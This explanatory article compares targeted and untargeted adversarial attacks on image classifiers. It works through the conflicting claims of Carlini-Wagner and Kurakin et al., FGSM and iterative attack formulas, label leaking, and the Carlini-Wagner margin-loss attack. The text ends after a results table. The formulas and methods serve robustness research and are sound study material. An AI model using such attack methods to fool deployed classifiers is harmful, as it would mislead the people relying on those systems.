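# Targeted and untargeted adversarial attacks: which is stronger, and why the evidence conflicts

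## The two claims and what "stronger" can mean

An adversarial attack makes a small, deliberate change to a machine-learning system's input to cause an error. Most research on these attacks concerns image classifiers, which give each picture one label from a fixed list. The change to a picture can be too faint for a person to notice. An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the classifier gives a specific wrong label that the attacker chose in advance. For example, a targeted attack meant to make the classifier label a stop sign as a speed limit sign fails if the classifier labels it "tree".

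Researchers have given opposite answers about which kind of attack is stronger. Carlini and Wagner (2016) wrote in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* that "untargeted attacks are strictly less powerful than targeted attacks". Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018) wrote in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* that "targeted attacks are much weaker than non-targeted" (untargeted) ones. Their paper reports on a contest that Google Brain ran for the 2017 NIPS machine-learning conference. Lindqvist (2021), in *Target Training Does Adversarial Training Without Adversarial Samples*, presented the two statements as conflicting and ran an experiment to decide between them.

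The two claims contradict each other only if both papers measure strength in the same way. Strength can mean several things here, and an attack that is stronger by one measure can be weaker by another. Explaining why requires a little of the mathematics of classifiers.

### Classifiers, perturbations and access

An image classifier takes as input a list of pixel brightness values, written x and usually scaled to lie between 0 and 1. From x, a neural network computes one score, called a logit, for each class. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising the constant e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results, so that the probabilities add up to 1. Softmax preserves the order of the classes, so the class with the largest logit also has the largest probability, and the classifier gives that class as its label.

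The attacker perturbs x to change that order. An untargeted attack succeeds if any wrong class overtakes the true one, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the chosen class overtakes every other class.

A norm measures the size of a perturbation. The L0 norm counts the changed values, the L2 norm is the straight-line distance, and the L∞ norm is the largest change to any single value. The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest perturbation the attacker may use in the stated norm. For example, an L∞ budget of 8/255 lets the attacker shift every value in the image by up to 8 of its 255 brightness steps. Fixing the norm and budget makes two attacks comparable, although no norm matches human perception perfectly, as Carlini and Wagner concede.

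*Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2019) describes two ways that attack programs search for a perturbation. Some take the budget as given and search within it for the input with the highest loss, a number that grows as the classifier's answer gets worse. Others look for the smallest perturbation that achieves the attacker's goal. Solving either problem exactly is usually infeasible for a realistic neural network, so practical attacks approximate. A failed search therefore does not prove that no adversarial input exists.

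How well the search goes depends partly on what the attacker can see. In a white-box attack, the attacker uses the model's weights and its gradients, which measure how the outputs respond to a small change in each input value. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the perturbation on one model and applies it to another that the attacker cannot inspect. This often works, but according to Kurakin and colleagues, the share of adversarial examples that carry over ranges from a few percent to almost 100%, depending on the models and the data. Some attackers fall in between, because they cannot see inside the model but can submit inputs and observe the probabilities or labels it returns.

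### The two goals and the choice of target

Let y be the true label and x′ the attacked input. An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives x′ any label other than y. A targeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives x′ a fixed label t different from y.

A targeted goal also needs a rule for choosing t, and the rule greatly affects how hard the attack is. Carlini and Wagner used three rules: the best-case target is the wrong class that is easiest to reach, the worst-case target is the hardest to reach, and the average-case target is a wrong class drawn at random. Which classes are easy or hard depends on the image. Among their handwritten digits, for example, a 7 was especially hard to turn into a 6.

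To find the best-case or worst-case target exactly, the attacker has to run the attack against every wrong class. This was too slow on ImageNet, a photograph dataset with 1,000 classes, so Carlini and Wagner used a random sample of 100 classes. A common substitute for the worst-case target is the least-likely class, which is the class the model gives the lowest probability on the clean input. Finding it takes much less computation.

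### The minimum over targets

Write d(x, t) for the size of the smallest perturbation that gives x the label t, and d(x) for the size of the smallest perturbation that gives x any wrong label. The two are related exactly:

d(x) = the minimum of d(x, t) over all classes t ≠ y

A perturbation that reaches any target class causes an error, so every targeted success is also an untargeted success. Every error also gives the input some particular wrong label, so the smallest perturbation that causes an error leads to some class t. No smaller perturbation can lead to t, because it too would cause an error. An untargeted search that always finds the smallest perturbation therefore does exactly as well as a targeted attack on the best-case target. Carlini and Wagner make much the same point in a footnote.

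*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019), a set of guidelines for testing defences, covers both goals with a single formula, the minimum distance from x to a set of admissible inputs. For an untargeted attack, the set contains every input the model misclassifies. For a targeted attack, it contains only the inputs the model labels as the target t. Because the targeted set is a subset of the untargeted one, its nearest input is at least as far from x.

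Practical tools use the same relation. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018) introduced CLEVER, a score that estimates how far an input can move before its label could change. For a given target, the method takes the gap between the logits of the predicted and target classes and divides it by an estimate of the fastest rate at which that gap can shrink near the input. The software library described in *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018) computes the untargeted score as the lowest targeted score over all wrong classes. CLEVER estimates a lower bound on the distance to a label change, whereas a successful attack gives an upper bound, but in both cases the untargeted distance is the minimum of the targeted distances.

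In a linear classifier, the logits change at a constant rate along any direction, so each wrong class meets the true class along a flat boundary. *DeepFool* (2015), which presents an untargeted attack, gives the smallest perturbation as the straight path to the closest of these boundaries.

### An example with three classes

Take a classifier with two input values, u and v, so that each input is a point in a plane. The true class has a constant logit of 1, class B has logit 2u, and class C has logit v. The attack starts at the origin, where the logits are 1, 0 and 0, so the predicted label is correct.

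To reach B, the attacker has to raise 2u above 1, which takes a distance of 0.5. To reach C, the attacker has to raise v above 1, which takes a distance of 1. Both shortest paths run along one axis, so the L2 and L∞ norms agree. The smallest untargeted perturbation is the lesser of the two distances, 0.5. If every search is exact, the outcomes at three budgets are as follows.

| Budget | Untargeted | Best-case target (B) | Random target | Worst-case target (C) |
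|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | fails | fails | fails | fails |
| 0.6 | succeeds | succeeds | succeeds half the time | fails |
| 1.1 | succeeds | succeeds | succeeds | succeeds |

At a budget of 0.6, the same attacker against the same model always succeeds under one goal, succeeds half the time under another, and always fails under a third. At 0.4 or 1.1, the success rate would be the same for all three goals, so the size of the gap in any published comparison depends partly on the budget.

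The example also shows why the least-likely class is an unreliable stand-in for the worst case. At the origin, the softmax gives B and C the same probability, about 21% each, although C's boundary is twice as far away. If we subtract 0.2 from B's logit everywhere, B becomes the least-likely class, but its boundary is at distance 0.6, still much closer than C's. The distance to a class's boundary depends on both the starting value of its logit and how fast the logit rises, and the probabilities on the clean input depend only on the starting values.

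### Four senses of "stronger"

In logic, one result is stronger than another if the first guarantees the second. Targeted attacks are stronger in this sense because their goal is stricter. *Improving adversarial robustness of deep neural networks by using semantic information* (2020) repeats the phrase "strictly less powerful" for untargeted attacks and explains that an example that achieves a targeted attack certainly achieves an untargeted one. This claim follows from the definitions, so no experiment could overturn it.

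Most experiments instead report a success rate, the share of inputs on which an attack achieves its own goal within the budget. By this measure, the stricter goal counts against the targeted attack. If both searches are exact and face the same inputs and budget, the untargeted success rate is always at least as high as the targeted one, however the target is chosen, because d(x) is never larger than d(x, t). In the example, at a budget of 0.6, the success rate is 100% for the untargeted attack and 50% for a random target. Kurakin and colleagues scored the entries in their contest this way, giving an untargeted attack a point for any wrong label and a targeted attack a point only for the requested label.

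Published rates still require careful comparison. Dong and colleagues compute the untargeted rate over the images that the classifier labelled correctly before the attack, but the targeted rate over all images. This difference matters when the classifier is often wrong on clean images. In both white-box and transfer attacks, an attacked image that receives the target label is an error. But a separate untargeted search, with its own loss function and path, may do worse than the targeted search on the same image, unless it always finds an error when one exists.

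An attack can also be called stronger if it reaches its goal with a smaller perturbation. By this measure too, an exact untargeted attack never needs a larger change than a targeted one, but the size of any advantage has to be measured. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, ran targeted and untargeted white-box attacks on classifiers for vegetable seeds, for dishes of food and for the AI generators behind synthetic images. For each dataset they trained models at four resolutions, from 64 × 64 to 400 × 400 pixels, and compared the two kinds of attack on the most robust model at each resolution. They recorded the mean squared error, the average of the squared changes to the input values, at which 90% of attacks had succeeded.

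The targeted attacks always needed larger perturbations than the untargeted ones. Their mean squared error was 2.2 to 3.9 times as large when averaged over target classes, and 3.0 to 6.5 times as large for the hardest target class. In the L2 norm, which is more commonly used and scales with the square root of that error, the targeted perturbations were about 1.5 to 2 times as large on average and 1.7 to 2.5 times as large for the hardest class. The gap is real, but perhaps smaller than "much weaker" would suggest.

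Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues also argue that the extra perturbation a targeted attack needs, relative to an untargeted one, should shrink as images grow. Their theorem assumes that every class occupies at least some fixed fraction of the input space, however many pixels the image has. Aiming at one class then adds a roughly constant amount to the L2 perturbation, which matters less in larger images because the L2 size for a given mean squared error grows with the square root of the number of input values. From the lowest resolution to the highest, the average L2 ratio fell from 1.95 to 1.5 on the seeds and from 1.89 to 1.62 on the food. On the generator dataset it fell at first and then rose to almost 2, which the researchers attributed to numerical noise in very small perturbations. The theorem is weak support because it also assumes that the images of each class spread fairly evenly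 through the input space. The researchers found that real images are concentrated in a tiny part of it, so tightly that the corresponding bound for untargeted attacks becomes vacuous.

In tests of defended models, "stronger" has another meaning, which is that the attack finds more errors of any kind. The results are usually summarized as robust accuracy, the share of inputs that the model still labels correctly under attack, so a stronger attack gives a lower figure. An attack may miss some adversarial inputs, but the ones it finds are real, so a weak attack makes the model look more robust than it is.

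Such a test can use targeted attacks in two ways. The first is to pick one target for each input, which may miss errors that a different target would find. Suppose every point in a test set were like the origin in the example. At budget 0.6 the true robust accuracy is 0%, but a test with one random target per point would give about 50%, because every run aimed at C ends with the label still correct. The second is a multi-target attack, which makes a separate targeted run for each of several wrong classes and counts any error. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) likewise defines success in a targeted run as any error. The chosen class only steers the search, so a run that ends in another wrong class still succeeds.

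If both searches are exact, a multi-target attack that covers every wrong class finds the same errors as an untargeted attack, by the minimum-over-targets relation. Any difference between them must come from imperfect search, as the three-class example shows. A common untargeted method increases the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the true class's probability. At the origin, the gradient of this loss points partly towards B and partly towards C, because raising either logit lowers the true class's probability. Suppose the attacker has an L2 budget of 0.52 and takes one step of that length along the gradient. The step ends near u = 0.47, v = 0.23, where B's logit is 0.93, just short of the 1 needed to change the label, so the untargeted attack fails. A step of the same length aimed at B alone ends at u = 0.52, where B's logit is 1.04, so the targeted attack succeeds.

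More untargeted steps would bend the path towards B and fix this failure, but the fix is less certain in real networks, which have curved boundaries and many more classes. Carlini and Wagner note that gradient descent can get stuck in a local minimum, a point from which every small step looks worse although a better solution exists elsewhere. A new run with a different target follows a different path and may avoid it. Trying every target takes 9 runs per image on a ten-class problem and 999 on ImageNet, so part of any advantage may come from having more attempts. A fair comparison would give the untargeted attack as many restarts.

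Carlini and colleagues write in their guidelines that an untargeted attack is "strictly easier" in theory, but that in practice targeting each of the wrong classes can give better results than a single untargeted run. They attribute this to how the attacks are implemented. Many untargeted attacks lower the confidence in the correct label, while targeted attacks raise the confidence in another, and the two operations are not exact inverses. They advise trying both kinds and stating which one produced each result. Carlini and Kurakin, who led the two papers whose statements seem to conflict, both coauthored the guidelines.

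## Early attacks and the least-likely class, 2013 to 2016

The paper that gave adversarial examples their name used a targeted search. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, took an image x and a chosen label t, and looked for the smallest perturbation r in the L2 norm that makes the network label x + r as t. This is the distance d(x, t) defined above. They approximated it by minimizing a weighted sum:

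c · |r| + loss(x + r, t)

The loss falls as the network becomes more confident in t, and the weight c controls how strongly the objective penalizes large perturbations. They minimized the objective with L-BFGS, a standard optimization routine, and searched over values of c to find a small perturbation that still produced the label t.

The search found an adversarial example with barely visible changes for every sample tested on every network. In the published examples for AlexNet, an early deep network for classifying ImageNet photographs, the target label was always "ostrich".

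Szegedy and colleagues mixed the two goals. Their search aimed for a chosen label, but their abstract describes the perturbation as one that maximizes the network's prediction error, which is an untargeted goal. They also fed examples made for one classifier of handwritten digits to other classifiers, and counted any misclassification as a success. Error rates on the other classifiers ranged from 2% to 87%. They did not report how often those classifiers gave the target label.

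Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced the slow search with a single untargeted step, the fast gradient sign method:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇J(x, y))

Here J(x, y) is the cross-entropy loss for the true label y, and ∇J is its gradient with respect to the pixels. The sign function keeps only whether each gradient entry is positive or negative, so every pixel moves up or down by the full budget ε.

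The method uses a linear approximation. If a model's output is a weighted sum of n inputs, the most damaging change within an L∞ budget of ε moves each input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign. This shifts the output by ε times n times the average absolute weight, so many tiny changes add up to a large one. With ε = 0.25 on pixel values between 0 and 1, this perturbation caused errors on 89.4% of the test digits in MNIST, the standard handwritten-digit dataset. For logistic regression with two classes, the perturbation is exactly the worst possible one within the budget. Targeted and untargeted attacks are also identical in that case, because there is only one wrong label.

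Goodfellow and colleagues noticed that some target classes are much harder to reach than others. In an appendix, they started from random noise and took one gradient step towards a chosen class of CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes. The success rate averaged 75.3%, ranging from 24.7% for airplanes to 100% for frogs and trucks. They expected lower rates on datasets with more classes, because a step towards one class can also raise the score of another.

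### Two iterative attacks

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, turned the single step into a series of small ones. Their basic iterative method is untargeted. It starts from the clean image and repeats this update:

x′ₙ₊₁ = clip(x′ₙ + α · sign(∇J(x′ₙ, y)))

If a pixel moves more than ε from its original value, the clip function sets it back to exactly ε away. The step size α was one brightness level out of 255, and the number of steps was the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε, which is 20 at ε = 16.

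In the same paper they introduced a targeted version, the iterative least-likely class method. The target t is the model's least-likely class for the clean image, and the update moves down the loss for t instead of up the loss for y:

x′ₙ₊₁ = clip(x′ₙ − α · sign(∇J(x′ₙ, t)))

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio targeted the least-likely class to produce more striking mistakes, not to make the attack stronger. They wrote that raising the loss of the true class was good enough for datasets with a few very different classes, but that on ImageNet it could produce uninteresting errors, such as mistaking one breed of sled dog for another. The least-likely class is usually very different from the true one, so targeting it produces errors such as labelling a dog as an airplane.

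### An experiment with both verdicts

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) tested both methods in a larger study, *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, using Inception v3, a Google image classifier trained on ImageNet. They attacked a normally trained copy with full access to its weights and measured top-1 accuracy, the share of images for which the model's most probable label is correct. Top-1 accuracy on clean images was 78.3%.

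| Budget ε (out of 255) | Accuracy under the untargeted iterative attack | Accuracy under the least-likely attack |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31.4% | 23.3% |
| 4 | 28.1% | 5.5% |
| 8 | 26.4% | 1.8% |
| 16 | 25.9% | 0.7% |

The targeted attack is stronger at every budget. The untargeted attack does most of its damage by ε = 2 and barely improves after that, even though the budget grows eightfold.

These figures count any error as a success, and the researchers did not report how often the model gave the target label. The minimum-over-targets relation implies that an exact untargeted search would have done at least as well as the least-likely attack. Yet on at least 25% of the images, the least-likely attack found an error within the budget and the untargeted attack did not. Extra attempts cannot explain this, because both methods ran once per image with the same step size and number of steps.

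The order reversed when the researchers tested the adversarial images on another model. They trained two copies of Inception v3, A and B, which differed only in their random starting weights and the order of the training examples. They used A to make adversarial versions of 1,000 images at ε = 16, then tested both copies on them. The transfer rate in the last row covers only images that A classified correctly before the attack and wrongly after it.

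| | One-step untargeted | Iterative untargeted | Iterative least-likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors on A, all images | 65% | 78% | 100% |
| Errors on B, all images | 52% | 51% | 32% |
| Transfer rate from A to B | 56% | 46% | 13% |

The 32% overstates the attack's effect because Inception v3 makes many mistakes without any attack. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) measured an error rate of 22.0% on clean images. The least-likely attack fooled A on almost every image but added only about 10 percentage points to B's error rate, while the untargeted iterative attack added about 29. The ratio of 29 to 10 is a little smaller than the ratio of 46% to 13%, because the transfer rate leaves out the images on which the untargeted attack had already failed against A.

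All these transfer figures also count any error as a success. They do not measure how often B gave the target label chosen for the attack on A, a harder test that later transfer methods were designed to pass.

Many of the untargeted errors on B may have been near misses. Kurakin and colleagues also recorded top-5 errors, in which the true label is not among the model's five most probable labels. On B, the top-5 error rate was 17% for the untargeted iterative attack and 12% for the least-likely attack, compared with about 6% on clean images. The gap between the attacks shrinks from 19 points to 5 by this measure. In most of the untargeted errors, B still ranked the true label among its top five, which is consistent with confusing similar breeds.

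The researchers suggested that iterative attacks overfit to the network they are run on, but did not test this. Overfitting could help explain why the one-step attack has the highest transfer rate, but it cannot by itself explain the difference between the two iterative attacks, which took the same number of steps. The researchers used random targets only with one-step attacks, so their results cannot separate the effect of having a target from the effect of choosing an unlikely one.

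The attack that is stronger on digital images can be weaker on photographs of them, even against the same network. In their physical-world paper, Kurakin and colleagues printed adversarial images, photographed them with a phone and gave the photographs to the network they had attacked. At ε = 16, the network's accuracy on the digital images was 1.0% for the least-likely attack and 28.4% for the untargeted iterative one. On the photographs, it was 60.0% and 49.0%. Each figure comes from only about a hundred images, and the images differed between attacks, so the 11-point gap on photographs would be weak evidence by itself. But the least-likely attack was weaker on photographs at all four values of ε. It was also weaker in a second test, which used only images that the network had confidently misclassified before printing. In that test, accuracy on the photographs was 87.5% for the least-likely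 attack and 60.0% for the untargeted iterative one.

### Why the untargeted attack stalled

The plateau near 26% needs an explanation, since the least-likely attack proved that more errors were possible. A plausible cause is the gradient of the cross-entropy loss, which becomes very small when the model is confident in the true label.

Write z for the logits and p for the softmax probabilities. The cross-entropy loss for the true label is then:

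J = −log p_y = −z_y + log(sum of exp(z_i) over all classes i)

The derivative of the last term with respect to the logit z_k is exp(z_k) divided by the sum, which is p_k. The term −z_y contributes −1 if k is the true class and nothing otherwise. So:

∂J/∂z_k = p_k − 1 if k = y, and p_k if k ≠ y

The gradient is the list of probabilities minus a "one-hot" list, which has a 1 for the labelled class and a 0 for every other class. *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* (2015), the paper that introduced Inception v3, has the same formula.

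Suppose the model gives a photograph of a husky a probability of 0.90 for "husky", 0.08 for "malamute" and 0.02 for all other classes together. The gradient of the untargeted loss is −0.10 for the husky logit, +0.08 for malamute and +0.02 for the rest combined. A step up this gradient lowers husky and mostly raises malamute, which produces the sled-dog errors. Now suppose the target is "airplane", which the model gives a probability of one in a million. The gradient of the targeted loss is almost −1 for airplane, +0.90 for husky and +0.08 for malamute. A step down this gradient raises airplane and lowers both dogs.

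The gradients also differ in size. If the model's confidence in "husky" rises to 0.999, the untargeted gradient on that logit shrinks from −0.10 to −0.001. The targeted gradient on the airplane logit stays close to −1, because it depends on the probability of airplane, which is still tiny. This difference would seriously handicap an untargeted attack whose steps are proportional to the gradient.

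But the attacks in this experiment use only the sign of the gradient. The chain rule multiplies each entry above by the gradient of that logit with respect to the pixels, then sums the results. Every term contains the factor 1 − p_y, and taking it out leaves a direction that lowers the true logit and raises the others in proportion to their share of the remaining probability. Multiplying a gradient by 0.1 or 0.001 does not change its signs, so each pixel still moves by a full brightness level. Shrinking the gradient could stop the attack only if rounding turned it into exact zeros or distorted it enough to change its signs.

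That is unlikely to have happened on a quarter of the images, because Inception v3's standard training uses label smoothing, which replaces the one-hot label with 0.9001 for the true class and 0.0001 for each of the other 999. This discourages extreme confidence. *Bag of Tricks for Image Classification with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) found that another network produced fewer extreme gaps between its top output and the average of the rest when trained with smoothing than without it.

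A later experiment is stronger evidence against the shrinking gradient explanation. In *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017) ran the same untargeted iterative sign method on Inception v3 at ε = 16, with 10 steps, and fooled the model on all 1,000 test images. They got the same result with steps of one brightness level, the size used in the 2016 experiment. All seven of their models had classified these images correctly before the attack, so the images were probably easier than average to classify, and perhaps harder to attack. The plateau therefore does not come from the untargeted goal, and the cross-entropy loss does not make it inevitable.

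One possible cause is label smoothing, though none of these papers tests it. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin and colleagues define J as the cost function used to train the model. If their attack code used the smoothed cost, the gradient on the true logit was p_y − 0.9001, instead of the p_y − 1 given by the unsmoothed cost. At a confidence of 0.95 this is about +0.05, so the attack would have raised the true logit and made the model more certain of the right answer. The least-likely attack would have avoided this problem, because the target class starts with a probability near zero and the gradient keeps raising that probability until it reaches about 0.9.

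The top-5 figures fit this account. Under the untargeted attack at ε = 16, top-1 accuracy was 25.9% and top-5 accuracy was 28.8%, whereas on clean images the two were almost 16 points apart. On nearly every attacked image, the true label either stayed in first place or fell out of the top five. An attack that moved in the right direction on some images and the wrong direction on others would produce this split, but other faults might too. There is also evidence against this account. In the physical-world paper, the same researchers define J as the plain −log p_y, without smoothing, and the untargeted iterative attack stalled there too. Rerunning the attack with each version of the loss would settle the question.

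### Label leaking

*Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* was mainly about adversarial training, a defence that mixes adversarial examples into the training data, but it also gave researchers another reason to prefer targeted attacks. It relied on one-step attacks because iterative attacks took a lot of computation to run at every training step and brought no benefit when tried.

A model trained with the fast gradient sign method scored 87.0% on images attacked with the same method at ε = 16, but only 76.6% on clean images. Kurakin and colleagues called the cause label leaking. The method uses the true label to compute the perturbation, and its single step changes the image in a simple, predictable way, so the model can learn to infer the label from the change. They define a label as leaked if the model classifies the adversarial image correctly when the attack used the true label, but wrongly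 when it did not.

The effect disappeared when they trained and tested with a one-step version of the least-likely attack, which never uses the true label. The model then scored 77.3% on clean images and 72.0% under attack. The effect also disappeared with iterative attacks, presumably because their output is less predictable.

They therefore advised against testing robustness with one-step methods that use the true label, and suggested a substitute that is still untargeted but uses the model's predicted label instead. For training, they recommended a single step towards the least-likely class or a random class. Models trained either way kept over 72% accuracy under the fast gradient sign method at ε = 16. A model trained with the predicted-label version kept only 40.0%, barely more than the 36.7% of a model with no adversarial training.

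The targeted step was also about as strong as the untargeted one. Against normally trained models, it caused errors on about 69% to 73% of images at budgets from 2 to 16, while the untargeted fast gradient sign method caused errors on 63% to 69% at budgets from 2 to 32. The large white-box gap between targeted and untargeted attacks appeared only with iterative attacks.

One-step tests were still unreliable when the attack did not use the true label. Tramèr and colleagues re-examined the Inception v3 model trained on the one-step least-likely attack. At ε = 16, that attack caused an error rate of only 26.6%, but adding a small random step before it raised the rate to 64.8%. Training had mostly weakened the attack by curving the loss so sharply around each image that a single gradient no longer pointed towards the errors.

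## Carlini and Wagner's claim that targeted attacks are more powerful

Carlini and Wagner call untargeted attacks "strictly less powerful" than targeted ones in the background section of *Towards Evaluating the Robustness* (2016). They cite no experiment to support this claim. A footnote describes an untargeted attack as a more efficient, but often less accurate, way of running a targeted attack for every class and keeping the closest result. They wanted the most accurate attack, so they set untargeted attacks aside and used targeted ones.

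"Strictly less powerful", in the sentence, means that the untargeted goal is less strict, which is the logical sense of "stronger" described earlier. The footnote's "often less accurate" refers to the search, since an untargeted program may return a larger perturbation than it needed to. Neither claim implies that targeted attacks succeed more often within a given budget, and the paper has no experiment designed to test that.

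Carlini and Wagner's reasons for preferring targeted attacks changed during 2016. In July, they wrote only that the targeted attack was "more powerful" (*Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, 2016). In the first draft of their longer paper, from August, they gave a reason based on measurement. If a classifier is 80% accurate, an untargeted attacker succeeds on the other 20% of images without changing them, because the classifier already mislabels them. The concern is fair, but testers can avoid the problem by discarding those images, as the final version does on ImageNet.

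### How the L2 attack works

The paper introduces attacks for the L0, L2 and L∞ norms. The L2 attack is the basic one. Given an image x and a target t, it looks for the smallest perturbation δ such that the network labels x + δ as t and every pixel stays between 0 and 1. Gradient descent cannot handle the condition on the label directly, because a label does not change smoothly. Carlini and Wagner therefore replace it with a loss f that is zero or less when the target has the largest logit. The version they settled on is a margin between logits:

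f(x′) = max( (largest z_i over all i ≠ t) − z_t, −κ )

With the confidence parameter κ set to 0, f is the lead that the strongest other class has over the target, and it stays at zero once the target is in front. The attack then minimizes a weighted sum, much as Szegedy and colleagues did in 2013:

|δ|² + c · f(x + δ)

If c is too small, the distance term dominates and the image never reaches the target class. If c is too large, the first steps of gradient descent reduce f by the quickest route regardless of distance, which can make the perturbation needlessly large. The best choice is usually the smallest c that works, so the attack looks for it by binary search. For their comparison of loss functions, Carlini and Wagner ran 20 rounds of this search, each with 10,000 steps of Adam, a common variant of gradient descent. In 70% of cases, the smallest working c gave a perturbation within 5%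 of the best achievable with any c, and in 98% of cases it was within 30%.

The three-class example from earlier shows what c does. The true class has logit 1 and the target B has logit 2u, so the attack minimizes u² + c · max(1 − 2u, 0). If c is below 0.5, the minimum is at u = c, where B's logit is still below 1 and the attack fails. If c is 0.5 or more, the minimum is at u = 0.5, exactly on B's boundary, so the smallest c that works gives the smallest perturbation, and so does every larger c. In a real network, the perturbation found depends on the path that gradient descent takes, and a large c can make the result worse.

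To keep the pixels in range, the attack optimizes a new variable w instead of δ:

x + δ = ½ (tanh(w) + 1)

The tanh function always lies between −1 and 1, so any value of w gives a valid image. The attack then rounds each pixel to one of the 256 brightness levels. If rounding spoils the result, a search adjusts pixels one at a time.

The attack can also start from several random points near the image to reduce the risk of stopping in a poor local minimum. In the August draft, this cut the average perturbation by 12%, which shows that a single targeted run does not reliably find the minimum either.

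Raising κ above 0 makes the search continue until the target leads by κ, which produces a more confident error but requires a larger perturbation. The main experiments use κ = 0, but a larger κ helps in transfer attacks. Carlini and Wagner trained two MNIST networks on separate halves of the training data and attacked one of them. The share of adversarial examples that also fooled the other rose steadily with κ and came close to 100% at about κ = 20.

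### The trouble with cross-entropy

Carlini and Wagner's attack uses a margin loss, whereas earlier attacks mostly used cross-entropy. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness* compares seven losses for targeted attacks on MNIST. Cross-entropy reached every target, but its L2 perturbations were 18% to 34% larger than those from the margin loss, depending on how the target was chosen and how pixels were kept in range. The paper calls cross-entropy the worst of the seven, but this does not quite match the results, because three losses based on probabilities reached a random target only 44% to 55% of the time with the tanh substitution.

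Carlini and Wagner attribute the poor result to the size of the gradient. They report that it averages about one millionth near the clean image and one half at the closest adversarial example. So c must be very large to move the image at all, but once the gradient grows, the same c makes the distance term negligible.

This explanation fits untargeted cross-entropy better than targeted cross-entropy. As the husky example showed, when the model is confident, only the untargeted gradient is tiny, so a targeted search doesn't need an enormous c.

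A more likely cause in targeted runs is that cross-entropy keeps falling after the target becomes the top class. In the three-class example, the smallest c that reaches B with cross-entropy is about 0.87. Doubling that c moves the solution from u = 0.5 to about u = 0.77, well past the boundary. With the margin loss, doubling the smallest working c does not move the solution.

The August draft gives a similar explanation for its own untargeted comparison of losses. An untargeted cross-entropy search minimizes log p_y, which has no lower limit, so the search can keep lowering the loss by moving further from the image. In Carlini and Wagner's draft experiments, cross-entropy needed perturbations 38% to 83% larger than the margin loss did. They also tried −log(2 − 2p_y), which is also a logarithm but cannot fall below −log 2. With the tanh substitution, its mean L2 perturbation was 1.11, the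 same as for the margin loss, compared with 2.03 for cross-entropy.

The draft and the final version used different networks, so the two ranges are only loosely comparable. Still, they suggest that when an attack trades loss against distance, cross-entropy hurts untargeted attacks more than targeted ones. If a comparison uses cross-entropy for both, the difference it finds may therefore come partly from the loss function.

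### Are untargeted searches less accurate?

The margin loss has an untargeted form too. Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2018), in *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, give it as:

f(x′) = max( z_y − (largest z_i over all i ≠ y), −κ )

At each step, the untargeted attack targets the wrong class with the largest logit, which may not have the closest boundary. Suppose we add 0.1 to C's logit everywhere in the three-class example. C's boundary is then at distance 0.9, while B's is still at 0.5. At the origin, C has the largest logit of the wrong classes, so the gradient changes only v, and once c is large enough the search ends on C's boundary, at 0.9. Two targeted runs would give 0.5 for B and 0.9 for C, and the smaller distance is the true minimum. The untargeted search's overestimate is the kind of inaccuracy the footnote describes.

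An untargeted attack can make a better choice. *DeepFool* estimates the distance to each other class's boundary by dividing the gap between that class's output and the current class's output by the length of the gap's gradient. It then steps towards the nearest boundary. In the modified example the estimates are 1/2 = 0.5 for B and 0.9/1 = 0.9 for C, so it goes straight to B. Boundaries in a real network are curved, so the attack re-estimates the distances after each step until the label changes, which usually takes fewer than three steps. It is greedy and does not guarantee the smallest perturbation. It also has no targeted version (*Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library*, 2016).

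Carlini and Wagner used DeepFool as their untargeted comparison in the L2 norm, and it needed larger perturbations than their own attack did on the best-case target. The mean perturbation on MNIST was 2.11 for DeepFool and 1.36 for their attack. The corresponding figures were 0.85 and 0.17 on CIFAR-10, a factor of five, and 0.91 and 0.32 on ImageNet.

Rony and colleagues got different results when they compared DeepFool with an untargeted version of the Carlini-Wagner attack. On CIFAR-10, DeepFool's perturbations were only 16% larger. On ImageNet they were 19% smaller, although that average leaves out the 1.5% of images on which DeepFool failed. DeepFool did badly only on MNIST, where it failed on about a quarter of the images.

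The networks and the code both differed. Carlini and Wagner wrote their own version of DeepFool, while Rony and colleagues took one from a software library. *AttackBench* (2024) compared more than 100 attack implementations and found faults that kept many of them from finding better solutions or from running at all. The factor of five on CIFAR-10 is therefore poor evidence that dropping the target makes an attack inaccurate, especially since it comes from comparing two different algorithms.

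A proper test of the footnote would run one algorithm both ways on the same images, then compare the untargeted result with the best targeted one. Rony and colleagues came close by running the Carlini-Wagner attack with both goals on the same networks, but for the targeted runs they report only the average and the hardest target. Their untargeted means were 1.40 on MNIST and 0.15 on CIFAR-10. Carlini and Wagner's best-case targeted means, from separately trained networks of the same design, were 1.36 and 0.17. If the untargeted search had been much less accurate, its means should have been clearly higher on both datasets. Dropping the target therefore probably reduced this attack's accuracy only slightly.

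### Distances and success rates

The main results of Carlini and Wagner are averages over 1,000 images per dataset. These are the mean L2 perturbations from their attack:

| Dataset | Best-case target | Random target | Worst-case target |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.36 | 1.76 | 2.60 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.51 |
| ImageNet | 0.32 | 0.96 | 2.22 |

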